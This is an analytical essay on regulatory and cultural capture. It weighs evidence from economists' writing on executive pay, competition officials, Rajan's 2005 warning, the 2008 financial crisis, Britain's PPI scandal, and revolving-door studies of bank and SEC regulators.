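Economists often need data that only firms have. A colleague of Zingales was offered a study with a payday lender after writing favourably about payday loans. The company had no say over her conclusions, but an embarrassing result would have put further collaboration in doubt. Economists can also earn money as expert witnesses, and companies defending lawsuits usually spend more on experts than the people suing them do. Journal editors may have business interests, and a young researcher who needs a publication to keep her job will seldom refuse an editor's request to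 soften a conclusion.

These are mostly material incentives. But Zingales also thinks that many economists, particularly in business schools, admire and envy successful business leaders and want to belong to their world. For them, an invitation to a conference with those leaders may matter more than a fee.

To look for bias, he took the 150 most downloaded pre-2008 papers on executive pay from an online archive. He dropped a few surveys and classified the other 144 by reading their abstracts. About 15% concluded that executives' pay was justified or too low, and 21% that it was too high. The rest took neither position.

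Zingales reports that papers in three leading economics journals had a clear pro-business bias. His tables imply that this result rests on only three papers. Two of them defended the level of pay and none criticised it. But if each paper had a 21% chance of being critical, a set of three would contain no critical paper about half the time. Neither the 16 sampled papers in finance journals nor the 17 in law reviews showed a significant bias.

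His other results rest on more papers. Papers that defended pay levels had about 78 more citations than others with the same number of downloads (the sample average was 83), but critical papers did not have significantly fewer than the rest. Among papers with at least one business school author, 19% defended pay and 16% criticised it, compared with 8% and 28% of papers with none. But one law professor, Lucian Bebchuk, had co-written 7% of the sample, much of it critical. When Zingales allowed for this, the gap in criticism shrank from 12 percentage points to 7 and was no longer statistically significant. The gap in defending pay stayed at about 10 points but was only weakly significant.

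Zingales also used a regular survey of senior economists at leading American universities. Those who had served on a corporate board were four times as likely as the others to disagree that the typical chief executive is paid more than he or she contributes to the firm. They reported no more confidence in their answers than the others did, which counts against the explanation that they knew more about the subject. Companies may also choose directors who already approve of high pay. Zingales replies that this makes little difference, since the industry can count on sympathetic professors either way. He is right as far as a regulator seeking an independent opinion is concerned, but the distinction matters to anyone trying to establish whether business changed the professors' minds.

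Executive pay is also only distantly related to bank safety. A closer example is a paper that Fannie Mae, a government-backed mortgage company, commissioned from well-known economists in 2002. They used historical data to estimate that the chance of a shock as severe as the one its capital rules assumed was below one in 500,000. The government had to rescue Fannie Mae in 2008. The economists may have been influenced by their client, or may simply have relied on data from quieter times, as the banks' models did.

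Academic theories don't always suit the industry they describe. Zingales points out that the theory of efficient markets, which implies that professional investors will struggle to beat the market, is unwelcome to much of the finance industry. The theory emerged when a research centre in Chicago gave all researchers access to share prices, so they didn't have to ask firms for data. Yet it also helped banks to argue against regulation, so it would be hard to say whether an official who believed it had taken the industry's side.

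### Competition policy

Competition officials stop firms from abusing market power and block mergers that would give them too much of it. They deal with every kind of business, so they have no single industry to identify with. But they constantly meet the lawyers and economists who represent large companies in competition cases. Broulík (2022) argues in *Cultural Capture of Competition Policy* that these practitioners could influence officials through all three of Kwak's mechanisms, in both the United States and the European Union.

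Law and economics leave many competition cases open. Broulík (2018) explains in *Social Capture of EU Competition Policy* that officials then fall back on general beliefs about whether markets correct themselves and whether governments can improve on them. Practitioners work mainly for companies that would rather be left alone. People who favour leaving markets alone are more likely to choose this work, and others may adopt that view because it is uncomfortable to argue all day for something they don't believe.

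Writing in ProMarket, Broulík reports that 52 of the 73 officials who left the competition bureau of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) between 2014 and April 2020, and whose next job he could trace, went into private practice. He also reports that 17 of the last 20 people to hold the top economics post in the Justice Department's antitrust division later joined an economic consultancy, and that a partner at a top law firm earns ten times as much as the FTC's chair. He thinks the risk is lower in the European Union, where practitioners rarely move into senior public posts and the gap in pay and prestige is smaller.

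These figures show that the two groups are close but, like bankers' high pay, they are consistent with both career ambition and admiration. Broulík claims only a risk, and notes that American competition policy has become more active in recent years with little support from most practitioners. If so, their shared outlook did not stop politicians and new officials from changing the policy.

On training, he observes that competition specialists have become suspicious of any argument that isn't based on economic logic. A shopkeeper who says that a dominant firm has too much power over her town may have a point, but she will probably need an economist to argue it for her. Requiring economic evidence also has the benefit of stopping officials from attacking firms merely for being large.

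### Rajan's warning

In August 2005 central bankers met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, to discuss the era of Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire as chairman of the Federal Reserve. Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, argued there in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005) that economies might in some conditions be more exposed to financial-sector turmoil than before, and he proposed ways to weaken managers' incentives to take excessive risks. The trader with a value-at-risk of zero has this sort of incentive if the bank pays a bonus on each month's profit, because the trader will almost always get one.

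In a prepared reply, *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn, 2005), Federal Reserve governor Donald Kohn described a "Greenspan doctrine". It held that the steps private firms take to protect themselves are generally quite effective, and that government regulation should be adopted only if it is "clearly superior" to them. Kohn gave several reasons for doubting Rajan. Output and inflation had varied much less over the previous twenty years. The sharp falls in share prices between 2001 and 2003 had not crippled lenders. Japan, which had kept the older, bank-based system, had suffered more than any other industrial economy. Most fund managers worked for institutions with a long-term interest in their reputation, which should stop those institutions from paying people to gamble.

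According to the interviewer Walker in *Raghuram Rajan*, Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, said the paper had a "slightly Luddite premise". The Week's *How an Indian predicted at Jackson Hole a future danger the world* (2026) describes the general mood as polite dismissal.

Kohn's reply was serious, and an honest economist could have agreed with it in 2005. He admitted that markets could become complacent, and he was right that rules on pay can backfire. But his evidence was weaker than it seemed, because Rajan was worried about rare events. Economists already knew how to calculate how little a quiet period shows about such events. Suppose the chance of a severe crisis each year is either 2% or 4%. The chance of twenty years without one is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, at the lower rate and 0.96²⁰, or about 44%, at the higher rate. Someone who started out thinking the two rates equally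 likely should, after twenty quiet years, put the chance that the lower one is correct at only 60%.

Kohn also expected that central banks could cushion the newer kinds of crisis more easily, by supplying cash and cutting interest rates. Golub and colleagues found the same confidence in the Federal Reserve's records. This confidence made being wrong about Rajan's warning seem less harmful.

The episode fits Kwak's mechanisms poorly. Rajan had trained as an economist like most of his audience, and he held one of the most prestigious posts in the profession. If the audience had mainly cared who was speaking, they should have been inclined to believe him. They objected to what he said, which is closer to prior ideology, or to a shared theory that left little room for his argument. The episode also shows that training doesn't determine what people think, since Rajan reached a different conclusion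 from many people with a similar education.

His warning did not change the IMF's message either, although he was its head of research. He had said at the start of his speech, *The Greenspan Era* (2005), that the views were his own, and the optimism that the evaluators later criticised continued for two more years.

Officials hear many predictions of disaster, and acting on all of them would have done a lot of harm. But they can fairly be criticized for setting different standards of proof. Rajan had to show that markets would fail, while those who relied on firms to control their own risks could point to a short run of good years. A shared framework starts to look like capture when its followers repeatedly apply the easier standard to whatever suits the industry. It is more likely to be the best science of its day when they hold welcome and unwelcome claims to the same standard and sometimes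 reach conclusions that firms dislike. One exchange at a conference can't establish a pattern, and the presumption against regulation that Kohn described may have come from Greenspan's own convictions.

Rajan said in the interview with Walker that people had convinced themselves "the smartest guys in the room" would know how to manage the risks. That suggests the prestige of firms such as Goldman Sachs did play a part, even if Rajan's own prestige did not help him. But he also recalled two people from the private sector saying that someone had to stop them from taking such risks. At least some people in the industry were therefore more worried about the risks than the officials who trusted the industry to manage them.

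## The 2008 financial crisis as the main case

Writers on cultural capture rely on the 2008 crisis more than on any other case. Their argument has four premises: regulators repeatedly gave the financial industry what it asked for, the resulting policies harmed the public, the officials who chose those policies sincerely believed they were serving the public, and they believed this partly because they were close to finance.

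The conclusion depends on all four. If the policies did no harm, there was no capture of any kind. If officials knew the policies were bad, they were probably protecting their budgets or careers. If their beliefs had nothing to do with their closeness to finance, the crisis was a failure of ideology or judgement.

### Favours and harm

The industry got many decisions it wanted, including looser capital requirements and the override of state consumer law. As Kwak points out, it wanted them because they raised short-run profits. But they did not serve every firm well for long. In *Federal Reserve Policy Before, During, and After the Fall*, the economist Alan Blinder (2014) describes the borrowing that the Securities and Exchange Commission permitted at the five big investment banks as "reckless". Two of the five, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, collapsed in 2008.

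In Kwak's account, deregulation let firms invent new kinds of mortgage that fed a housing bubble. Firms then turned the mortgages into huge volumes of securities, concentrated the risk with custom-made derivatives, and paid for much of this with short-term debt. When house prices fell, the losses spread through the whole financial system.

It is harder to say how much of this regulators could have prevented. Blinder thinks that the worst mortgage lending probably happened outside the regulated banking industry, and that the Federal Reserve alone could not have stopped the growth in borrowing. He also doubts that higher interest rates would have prevented the bubble, since Britain had higher rates and still had a housing boom.

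Proving capture also requires showing that officials could have seen the harm coming. Kwak accepts that plausible arguments supported many of the policies. The strongest evidence against the regulators concerns mortgages. In 1994 Congress passed the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act to protect people taking out home loans with certain high-cost terms, whoever the lender was. When the Federal Reserve decided not to examine nonbank lenders for consumer protection, it left out many of the firms that made such loans. This seems to Kwak to contradict the law's intent. If so, the decision comes close to meeting Carpenter's standard of proof, which relies on the intent of statutes.

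The Federal Reserve also had plenty of warning. Blinder cites Ned Gramlich, a Fed governor who raised concerns as early as 2000, an article by the economist Dean Baker in 2002, and many press reports in 2003 and 2004. Bank regulators needed no new powers to act on these warnings. Blinder gives all U.S. bank regulators a failing grade for this period. His opinion carries some weight because he was the Fed's vice chairman in the mid-1990s and has defended much of what it did later.

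The case is weaker for the capital rules, since officials had good reason to want to replace the crude old ones.

### Buiter and Blinder at Jackson Hole

In August 2008, three years after Rajan's warning, Buiter presented his paper on cognitive capture at the same annual conference. He compared how the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England had handled the first year of the crisis. He thought the European Central Bank had handled the immediate emergency best and the Bank of England worst. He criticized the Federal Reserve mainly for rescuing firms on terms that would encourage them to be reckless again.

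In March 2008, for example, the Federal Reserve began lending to large securities dealers against assets that had become hard to sell. It let each dealer's clearing bank, which acted as the dealer's agent, value those assets. Buiter thought this invited the dealer and the bank to overstate the value together. The same month, the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns by lending $29 billion against $30 billion of Bear Stearns's worst assets. JPMorgan would bear only the first $1 billion of any loss, and Bear Stearns's shareholders still received $10 a share.

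Buiter argued that better options were available in each case, and that this was clear without hindsight. The Federal Reserve could have valued the assets itself, as the European Central Bank did, and a special insolvency procedure could have made shareholders and managers bear more of the cost. He thought a key reason the Fed hadn't done better was that it "listens to Wall Street and believes what it hears".

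He found the same sympathy in two sets of interest-rate cuts. In September 1998 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) persuaded a group of banks to rescue Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund whose failure threatened its lenders. The banks put up the money, but the Federal Reserve still cut interest rates in October and November. People began to talk of a "Greenspan put", meaning that the Federal Reserve would cut rates whenever markets fell far enough. The name comes from the put option, a contract that guarantees its owner a minimum price for a share.

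The other episode began on Monday 21 January 2008, when European share prices fell sharply while American markets were closed for a holiday. The Federal Reserve held an unscheduled meeting and cut its rate by 0.75 percentage points, announcing the cut the next day outside normal working hours. Buiter found no news that might have prompted the cut except the fall in share prices and the resulting fear in the financial sector. Part of the fall may have come from a French bank, Société Générale, selling off positions left by a rogue trader, and those sales would have been weak evidence about the American economy. But the Federal Reserve apparently didn't know about the trader, so it can't fairly be blamed for not allowing for the sales.

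Buiter admits that a rate cut after a fall in share prices doesn't prove sympathy for shareholders. Lower share prices reduce people's wealth and therefore their spending, and may also be an early sign of a recession. A neutral central bank might, for example, cut rates by half a point for every 1% it expected output to fall. If lower share prices reduced output by 0.4% and signalled a further fall of 0.5%, it would cut rates by 0.45 points, and the remaining 0.3 points of a 0.75-point cut might show undue concern for Wall Street. But if they signalled a further fall of 1.1%, the neutral cut would be the full 0.75 points. Buiter judges the actual cuts too large to justify in this way, but he does not estimate the excess.

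Buiter's comparison of the three central banks has a similar problem. He suspected that the Federal Reserve was the most captured because, unlike the other two, it supervised banks. But the law required the Fed to promote employment as well as stable prices, whereas the other two had to put stable prices first. The Fed would therefore be expected to cut rates more readily when the economy weakened, even without any influence from bankers. Buiter also thought it quite likely that the European Central Bank was encouraging future recklessness through the way it valued banks' assets, although it did not supervise banks.

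Blinder, whom the organisers had asked to respond to the paper, thought the Federal Reserve had done fairly well under the circumstances. Macroblog's *Deep questions from Jackson Hole* (2008), written at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, called his defence "forthright (and witty)". In a note to the revised paper, Buiter wrote that Blinder had shown it was possible to be "extremely funny and quite wrong on the substance". A Wall Street Journal blog reported that few participants seemed to agree with Buiter, according to Tax Justice Network's *Fireworks at Jackson Hole* (2008). Their reaction is poor evidence either way, because central bankers would probably have rejected the charge whether or not it was true.

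In his 2014 chapter, Blinder argues that the Federal Reserve was slow to cut rates. On 7 August 2007, two days before he thinks the crisis began, its interest-rate committee still named inflation as its main concern. It first cut rates on 18 September, then waited six weeks before cutting them again. Blinder adds that the Federal Reserve lost nothing on the Bear Stearns assets. He and the economist Mark Zandi estimated that without the government's financial rescue measures, the unemployment rate would have risen nearly 3 percentage points more.

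Events soon supported Blinder on interest rates. Buiter had accused Wall Street of exaggerating how badly its troubles would hurt the wider economy, and the Federal Reserve of overestimating the damage. His revised paper is dated 14 September 2008, the day before Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. By mid-December the Federal Reserve had cut its rate almost to zero. Wall Street had a strong interest in lower rates, but its warnings were closer to the truth than Buiter's reassurance, and an official could have believed them without being captured.

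Buiter's criticism of the lending terms is stronger. Insuring a house for free is a bad bargain even if the house never burns down, and in the same way the Federal Reserve may have charged too little for the risk it took on Bear Stearns even though it lost no money.

Blinder considers the Federal Reserve's biggest error to be the decision to let Lehman Brothers fail. That decision counts against Buiter's theory, because an agency that had fully adopted Wall Street's aims would surely have tried harder to save one of its largest firms. The Treasury shares responsibility for the decision, and officials did try to find a buyer. Still, the failure suggests that any influence Wall Street had over the Federal Reserve was limited.

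The two economists disagreed less about the years before the crisis. Wrightson's *Blinder, Alan* (2008) records that in March 2008, five months before the conference, Blinder said he would give Greenspan "poor marks" for bank supervision. At the conference he defended how the Federal Reserve fought the crisis, but he did not claim it had done enough to prevent one.

### Sincere belief and Wall Street's prestige

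The best evidence that Federal Reserve officials were sincere is that they expressed the same confidence in their private interest-rate meetings as they did in public. They knew that the transcripts would stay closed for five years, so if they had secretly expected a disaster and kept quiet to please the banks, some sign of it should have appeared in them.

It is less certain that regulators at other agencies were sincere. For example, the Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees, which is an obvious financial explanation for its leniency.

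In *13 Bankers*, Johnson and Kwak tried to explain why so many officials sincerely held beliefs that suited Wall Street. They argued that the industry's power came from political donations, the movement of its people into government, and "cultural capital", meaning the idea that unrestricted finance is always good for society. Kwak says people adopted this idea partly because it conferred prestige. The economist Joseph Stiglitz put more weight on the people officials associated with, who he thought could bring them to believe "what's good for Wall Street is good for America".

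This account would explain why the belief spread among people no bank was paying. It is hard to test, though, because a theory can be both fashionable and convincing. Kwak's evidence that officials were close to the industry is also mostly indirect. He reports that 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010, and suggests that regulators and the industry's representatives were "the same people" at different points in their careers. The figure doesn't show what any of them believed while they were regulators.

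A few people inside the agencies worried about adopting Wall Street's outlook. While the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating Goldman Sachs after the crisis, James Kidney, one of its lawyers, warned colleagues in an e-mail not to "adopt the thinking of those sponsoring these structures", meaning complex mortgage securities. Kwak believes that Kidney's colleagues wanted to feel part of a sophisticated club. Kidney was well placed to judge his colleagues' thinking, so his warning is stronger evidence than an outsider's suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the danger was real.

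Other evidence suggests that closeness to finance could help officials see the crisis. In Equitable Growth's *Reading the Federal Reserve’s 2008 Meeting Transcripts*, the economist Brad DeLong identifies only five participants in the interest-rate meetings who broadly understood the situation. One was William Dudley, who ran the New York Fed's markets group and had earlier been Goldman Sachs's chief US economist. One person can't settle the matter, but if closeness to Wall Street had been the main reason the committee failed to see the problem, Dudley should have been among the last to notice it.

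Gramlich's warnings are also hard to explain by group loyalty or status. Like Rajan, Gramlich was an economist in a senior post, and the other Federal Reserve governors had good reason to see him as one of their own. Outsiders had raised similar concerns. If the Federal Reserve ignored both, its officials may have been reacting to what was said rather than who said it. A defender of Kwak could reply that Gramlich was an academic with little of Wall Street's glamour, and that the governors would have listened to a banker who said the same thing, though nobody tested this.

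### Inside the New York Fed

The most direct evidence about supervisors comes from a review the New York Fed itself commissioned. In 2009 Dudley, by then its president, asked David Beim what it should learn from the crisis. Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, had spent more than twenty years as an investment banker. He worked through the summer with eight of the New York Fed's senior vice presidents, and Dudley asked for complete candour. The report was confidential, but the official commission investigating the crisis obtained it by subpoena and published it.

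*Testimony of David O. Beim* (2014) summarised the findings for a Senate subcommittee. Officers deferred to their superiors as if in an army, hoarded knowledge in separate departments, and were afraid to speak up. They valued consensus so highly that ideas got "vetted to death". Some people thought supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference", and so had been less aggressive in looking for problems and following up on those they found. One supervisor described his experience in terms of regulatory capture, according to a ProPublica article republished by Common Dreams (2014). *Regulatory Capture Old News for Community Banks* (2014), from ICBA, a trade group for small banks, notes that New York Fed officials asked Beim to remove the phrase "regulatory capture".

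The review is valuable because insiders spoke in confidence to someone their employer had chosen. But they were looking back after the crisis, when many would have wished they had been tougher. Beim collected their opinions and did not compare how the New York Fed treated particular banks with how it should have treated them.

Beim told the subcommittee that he had found no evidence that the New York Fed put the banks' interests ahead of the public's, but that he had found a great deal of what he called "weak" capture. He meant that a regulator fails to enforce its rules strictly, which is not what Carpenter and Moss mean by the term.

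He explained this timidity mainly by self-interest. Regulators want to get on with their bosses, and he believed that able mid-career regulators all had some hope of a better-paid job at a bank. His testimony does not show that he measured how common such hopes were, and the next section covers other evidence on that question.

Beim also blamed the gap between what banks and regulators know. Around 1980 he was building up a bank's business in swaps, then a new kind of derivative, and the New York Fed asked to send a team to learn about them. He talked to the officials for several hours, but they still understood swaps far less well than the bankers who traded them every day. He said a regulator can demand figures but needs the bank's cooperation to learn what they mean, and that confrontation usually gets it only the figures.

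If Beim is right, an examiner might be polite to bankers because she needs their help. The New York Fed's own habits could also explain some of the deference, since someone who has learned never to contradict a superior may find it hard to contradict a bank's chief executive, even without any special admiration for bankers. The review is therefore much stronger evidence that supervisors were too lenient than that cultural capture was the reason.

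In September 2014 ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published recordings that suggested the problem had continued. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner, had secretly recorded conversations about the supervision of Goldman Sachs before the New York Fed dismissed her in 2012. According to Beim, the recordings include a senior supervisor telling colleagues he would press Goldman hard, then behaving very timidly toward the bank. Beim thought the recordings seemed to confirm that the Federal Reserve still enforced its rules mildly against big banks.

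The New York Fed rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it had fired Segarra because of her performance. Segarra had sued in 2013, claiming it fired her for refusing to change a finding that Goldman lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest. A federal judge threw out the case in 2014 because the law protecting whistleblowers at banking agencies did not cover her complaint, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. The courts did not decide whether the New York Fed had been too lenient with Goldman.

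Recordings don't depend on anyone's memory of what officials said. But journalists chose the excerpts for broadcast, and a supervisor who is mild in a meeting may doubt his legal powers or plan to follow up in writing. The recordings also date from years after the crisis, so they can suggest that a habit of deference persisted, but they can't show why regulators were lenient in 2004.

### Congress, ideology, fragmentation and error

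Some of the leniency came from Congress, which passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act in 2000. The act barred agencies from regulating derivatives that firms traded privately with one another. An agency that obeyed it was following Congress's instructions, even if the industry had lobbied for the law. But Congress's decision doesn't explain the leniency on mortgages, because Congress had given the Federal Reserve powers over them that the Fed chose not to use.

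Free-market ideology explains the mortgage decisions better. An official who believed that lenders would protect their own reputations had a reason to leave them alone. The Federal Reserve's examiners probably also had little contact with nonbank lenders they never examined, although some of these lenders belonged to banking groups the Fed oversaw. Personal ties should matter least here, yet Blinder thinks this is where regulators failed most plainly. Johnson and Kwak could answer that finance had helped make the ideology popular. That may be true, but the ideology also shaped airline and trucking policy, so Wall Street can't have been its only source.

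The division of powers among agencies mattered too. Blinder counts six American agencies that share the blame. The Federal Reserve oversaw companies that owned banks, while the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency oversaw many of the banks themselves, and the Federal Reserve often met obstacles when it tried to look into those banks. It could see almost nothing inside the large investment banks. Most mortgage brokers and nonbank mortgage lenders effectively had no regulator. These gaps help explain why nobody saw the whole danger, but they do not explain why agencies ignored the parts they could see.

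Officials may also have simply been wrong. Buiter himself lists six analytical errors behind the Federal Reserve's poor economic record, such as focusing on a measure of inflation that leaves out food and fuel. Kwak objects that the mistakes before the crisis mostly favoured the industry. If each mistake were equally likely to help or hurt the industry, the chance of six in a row helping it would be 1 in 64.

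That calculation makes the pattern look more suspicious than it is. A single belief that markets correct themselves could have produced all six mistakes, so they weren't independent. Hindsight also distorts the count, because an overly strict rule might have made loans more expensive for years without causing a crisis that anyone would investigate.

### Payment protection insurance in Britain

The political scientist Eva Heims is one of the few researchers who have followed a single regulatory failure closely enough to see how such causes combine. She studied payment protection insurance (PPI), which British banks sold with loans and credit cards. It was meant to cover repayments if a borrower fell ill or lost their job. Banks sold it to many people who didn't want it or could never have made a claim, and eventually had to pay customers more than £38 billion in compensation. The regulator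 was the Financial Services Authority, which Adair Turner later chaired.

Heims (2025), in *The limits of regulatory capture*, argues that people invoke capture too easily to explain why regulators fail. She used process tracing, in which a researcher reconstructs how a decision was made and checks whether the evidence at each stage fits a proposed cause. If capture explained a delay, for example, a researcher would expect to find that the industry pressed for it and that officials gave way or came to share the industry's view, not just that the delay saved banks money.

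Heims examined the Authority's decisions about PPI from three perspectives: capture, organisational reputation and organisational blind spots. The reputation perspective holds that an agency cares how politicians, the press, firms and the public see it, and chooses which problems to pursue accordingly. It might neglect a problem that nobody expects it to solve, then act firmly once critics start to blame it. Blind spots arise, even without lobbying, from the way an agency divides its work and decides what information to collect. For instance, a regulator that watches whether insurers can pay claims may not notice that customers were never eligible to make them.

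She found that all three perspectives were needed to explain how the Authority dealt with PPI. Outside pressures on the agency interacted with constraints inside it. For example, an industry's arguments may have more effect on an agency that collects little information of its own about the harm, or that would lose standing by admitting it had missed something.

The study is evidence against capture as the whole explanation, but it doesn't exonerate the industry, since capture was one of the three perspectives Heims needed. Its main weakness is that it covers only one product and one agency. Three explanations will also nearly always fit a complicated history better than one, so the study's argument depends heavily on whether the records show that each played a part. Process tracing is meant to check this, and research on capture has seldom used a method as demanding. In the conference paper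 *When Regulators Fail*, Heims writes that evidence of a causal link between industry influence and what regulators do is "severely lacking".

Heims's approach suggests a plausible explanation of the American mortgage failure. The Federal Reserve's reputation rested mainly on controlling inflation and keeping the economy growing, so it had little to gain from policing loan brokers. Its interest-rate committee's failure to connect the housing market with mortgage securities is the kind of blind spot she describes. Officials would then have had little reason to doubt bankers' reassurances and no convenient way to check them. On this explanation, closeness to finance made matters worse, but there might have been a serious failure without it.

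### Which premises survive

The claim that policy favoured the industry holds up for the years before the crisis, though Congress ordered some of those policies. The claim that this caused harm is strongest for mortgages, where officials had both legal powers and repeated warnings. For the capital rules, it depends more on hindsight. The Federal Reserve's officials seem to have been sincere, but that can't be assumed of officials at every agency.

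The claim that closeness to finance shaped officials' beliefs is plausible but unproven. Beim's review and the Segarra recordings point to deference but don't establish its cause, and many officials' ideology would have led them to the same decisions anyway. Better evidence would come from comparing officials who started with similar views and faced similar cases, but differed in how close they were to the industry. If those with closer ties became more lenient over time, and their job prospects couldn't explain the change, Kwak's explanation would have much stronger support than the crisis provides.

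## Can the effect be separated from career incentives?

Comparing officials by how close they are to an industry doesn't easily separate a shared outlook from career incentives, because those with the closest ties are often also the most likely to work for it later. Suppose a former banker becomes an examiner and accepts a bank's low reserve for loan losses. He may still feel kinship with bankers, or he may want to return to banking on a better salary. Ten years of lending may also have taught him that reserves like this one are usually enough, in which case he hasn't been lenient. His CV and his decision aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

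Economists call this an identification problem because several causes fit the data equally well, and collecting more of the same data doesn't help. Researchers have to find people, or moments in a career, where those causes would lead to different behavior. Most who have tried this have studied the revolving door, the movement of people between a regulator and the firms it regulates.

### What each explanation predicts

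An official who hopes for a job in the industry has an obvious reason to be lenient, but she may also have a reason to be strict. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2015) traces this idea to models that the economists Che and Salant published in 1995. If a law firm wants to hire someone who understands a regulator's rules, she can best prepare by becoming good at enforcing them. If the firm can't judge her ability directly, it will look at her record, so winning tough cases helps her.

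Under the schooling hypothesis, officials may favour complicated rules because they can later sell their knowledge of them (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014, *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*). Needless complexity could then harm the public even if no official was ever lenient.

The table compares what each explanation predicts for three groups of officials.

| Explanation | Came from the industry, never went back | Came from elsewhere, later joined the industry | Neither |
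|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | Lenient toward the industry in general | Lenient only if kinship developed on the job | Lenient only if contact or training created kinship |
| Hope of a job, won by leniency | No effect | Lenient toward likely employers, mostly when they are hiring | No effect |
| Schooling | No effect | Stricter, especially where employers value it | No effect |
| Better knowledge | Milder or stricter as the case deserves, with fewer mistakes | No effect | No effect |

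Regulators who came from the industry and never went back are the most useful group for testing cultural capture, though some of them may have looked for industry jobs and failed to get them.

The decisions of examiners who leave for industry are harder to interpret because those examiners chose to leave. Suppose an agency has 100 examiners, and none of them ever thinks about a future job while deciding a case. Forty feel kinship with bankers and so approve 70% of the reserves they see, while the other 60 approve 60%. Half of the first group later join banks because they like bankers, compared with a tenth of the second group. The 26 who leave will have approved about 68% of reserves, and the 74 who stay about 63%. A researcher might conclude from this gap that examiners were lenient in order to get jobs at banks, although kinship caused all of it.

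Opposite influences can also cancel out, which makes both hard to detect. If a lawyer's sense of kinship with the industry lowers the penalties she seeks by 10%, and her wish to impress future employers raises them by about as much, her record will look like everyone else's.

### Commissioners and central bankers

The political scientist Jeffrey Cohen examined the jobs commissioners held before and after serving on the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telephones, in a 1986 study. According to deHaan and colleagues, he found that commissioners who had worked in the industry supported it more, as William Gormley had found in 1979. Lucca and colleagues report that he also found that commissioners who later took industry jobs voted more in the industry's favour in their final year.

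The shift in the final year looks like the effect of job-hunting. Friendships and habits of thought build up slowly, so they shouldn't matter more just before someone leaves. The effect of earlier industry work looks more like kinship with the industry, but the economist Ernesto Dal Bó objected that it is hard to separate from party politics. A president who favours business may appoint people from the industry who would have voted the same way even if they had never worked there. The commission also had no more than seven members at a time, so a few unusual careers could have influenced either result.

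In *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (2013), Christopher Adolph examined central bankers' careers in many countries and found that those with a background in private finance tended to pursue lower inflation than those who had made their careers in government. Adolph allows that a career may shape what central bankers believe, and that they may also want to please the sector where they hope to work next. His results are good evidence that officials' backgrounds help to predict their policies, but weaker evidence of capture, since low inflation may serve the public as well as banks.

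### Where bank regulators go

Lucca and colleagues collected 34,064 CVs that current and former American bank regulators had posted on a professional networking site. They reasoned that if banks rewarded leniency with jobs, fewer regulators should move to the private sector when their agency was strict. Under the schooling hypothesis, more people should join agencies during strict periods to learn the rules, and more should leave to profit from knowing them.

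The study measured strictness by counting the most severe formal actions each regulator took in each state and year, such as orders to stop a practice and terminations of deposit insurance. When enforcement was more intense, more people joined the agencies and more left for private firms, though the increase in departures was smaller. The pattern held in comparisons of different states in the same year, so the national economy alone didn't explain it.

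These results fit the schooling explanation better than an exchange of leniency for jobs. But the results are for whole agencies, while the alleged exchange is between individuals and firms. Banks under regulatory orders in a strict year need people who understand those orders, but they could still hire the agency's most lenient examiners. Lucca and colleagues call their own evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent" and accept that it can't rule out distortions at a finer level.

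Their CVs also suggest that outside jobs have become relevant to more regulators. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Regulators with more education left sooner.

In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) studied firms that hire former regulators. Their sample covered executives of 994 listed financial firms, according to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, and 31% of the firms had at least one director or senior executive who had worked for a financial regulator. Between 2001 and 2015, a firm's share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry on the day it announced such a hire. The rise alone doesn't show whether investors expected the new hire to bring expertise or favours.

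The changes that followed these hires favour expertise as the explanation. In the quarter after a firm hired an executive from its own regulator, its firm-specific share-price volatility was lower by about 7.5% of the average. Firms also borrowed less and paid smaller dividends. None of this happened when the new executive had no regulatory experience or came from an agency that didn't regulate the firm. Shive and Forster found little sign of weaker enforcement or lower fines in the two years before and after a hire, and they conclude that any exchange of favours "is not flagrant". But they could count only the actions that regulators disclosed, so their data would miss a supervisor who quietly let a weakness pass.

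Officials who go into business do not always join the industry they dealt with in government. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reports that 495 of the 6,430 directors and executive officers at America's 500 largest listed companies had worked in government. Only 128 of them had stayed in the same sector. These are directors and senior executives, however, and a junior examiner's prospects may be more closely tied to the banks she examines.

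### Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission

deHaan and colleagues were able to link officials to their own decisions. From court records they identified 336 lawyers who had worked for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 284 civil cases about false accounts, filed between 1990 and 2007. By July 2011, 58% were still at the SEC and 31% had joined private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether there were also criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

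SEC lawyers who later joined law firms had won higher damages in cases that involved damages, but their records were otherwise similar to their colleagues'. Those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been clearly tougher. Moving from the middle of the sample to the 75th percentile on this measure was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings, and a 7.4% higher likelihood that the SEC charged the chief executive.

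This is what the schooling hypothesis predicts, since these firms have the most use for someone who knows how the SEC works. Ability could also explain it, because the best lawyers may win more and get the best offers. The results hardly changed when the researchers controlled for education, experience and each lawyer's estimated likelihood of leaving, but none of these measures ability very well.

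But they also found that damages were lower when the defending law firms employed more former SEC lawyers. That could be a cultural effect, because an SEC lawyer may go easier on former colleagues she likes even if she wants nothing from them. It could also mean that former SEC lawyers are good at defending clients.

The study comes closest to testing the effect of a shared background when it compares SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms with those who had not. deHaan and colleagues had career histories for 195 lawyer-case pairs, 141 of which involved a lawyer from a law firm. They found no systematic difference in toughness between the two groups.

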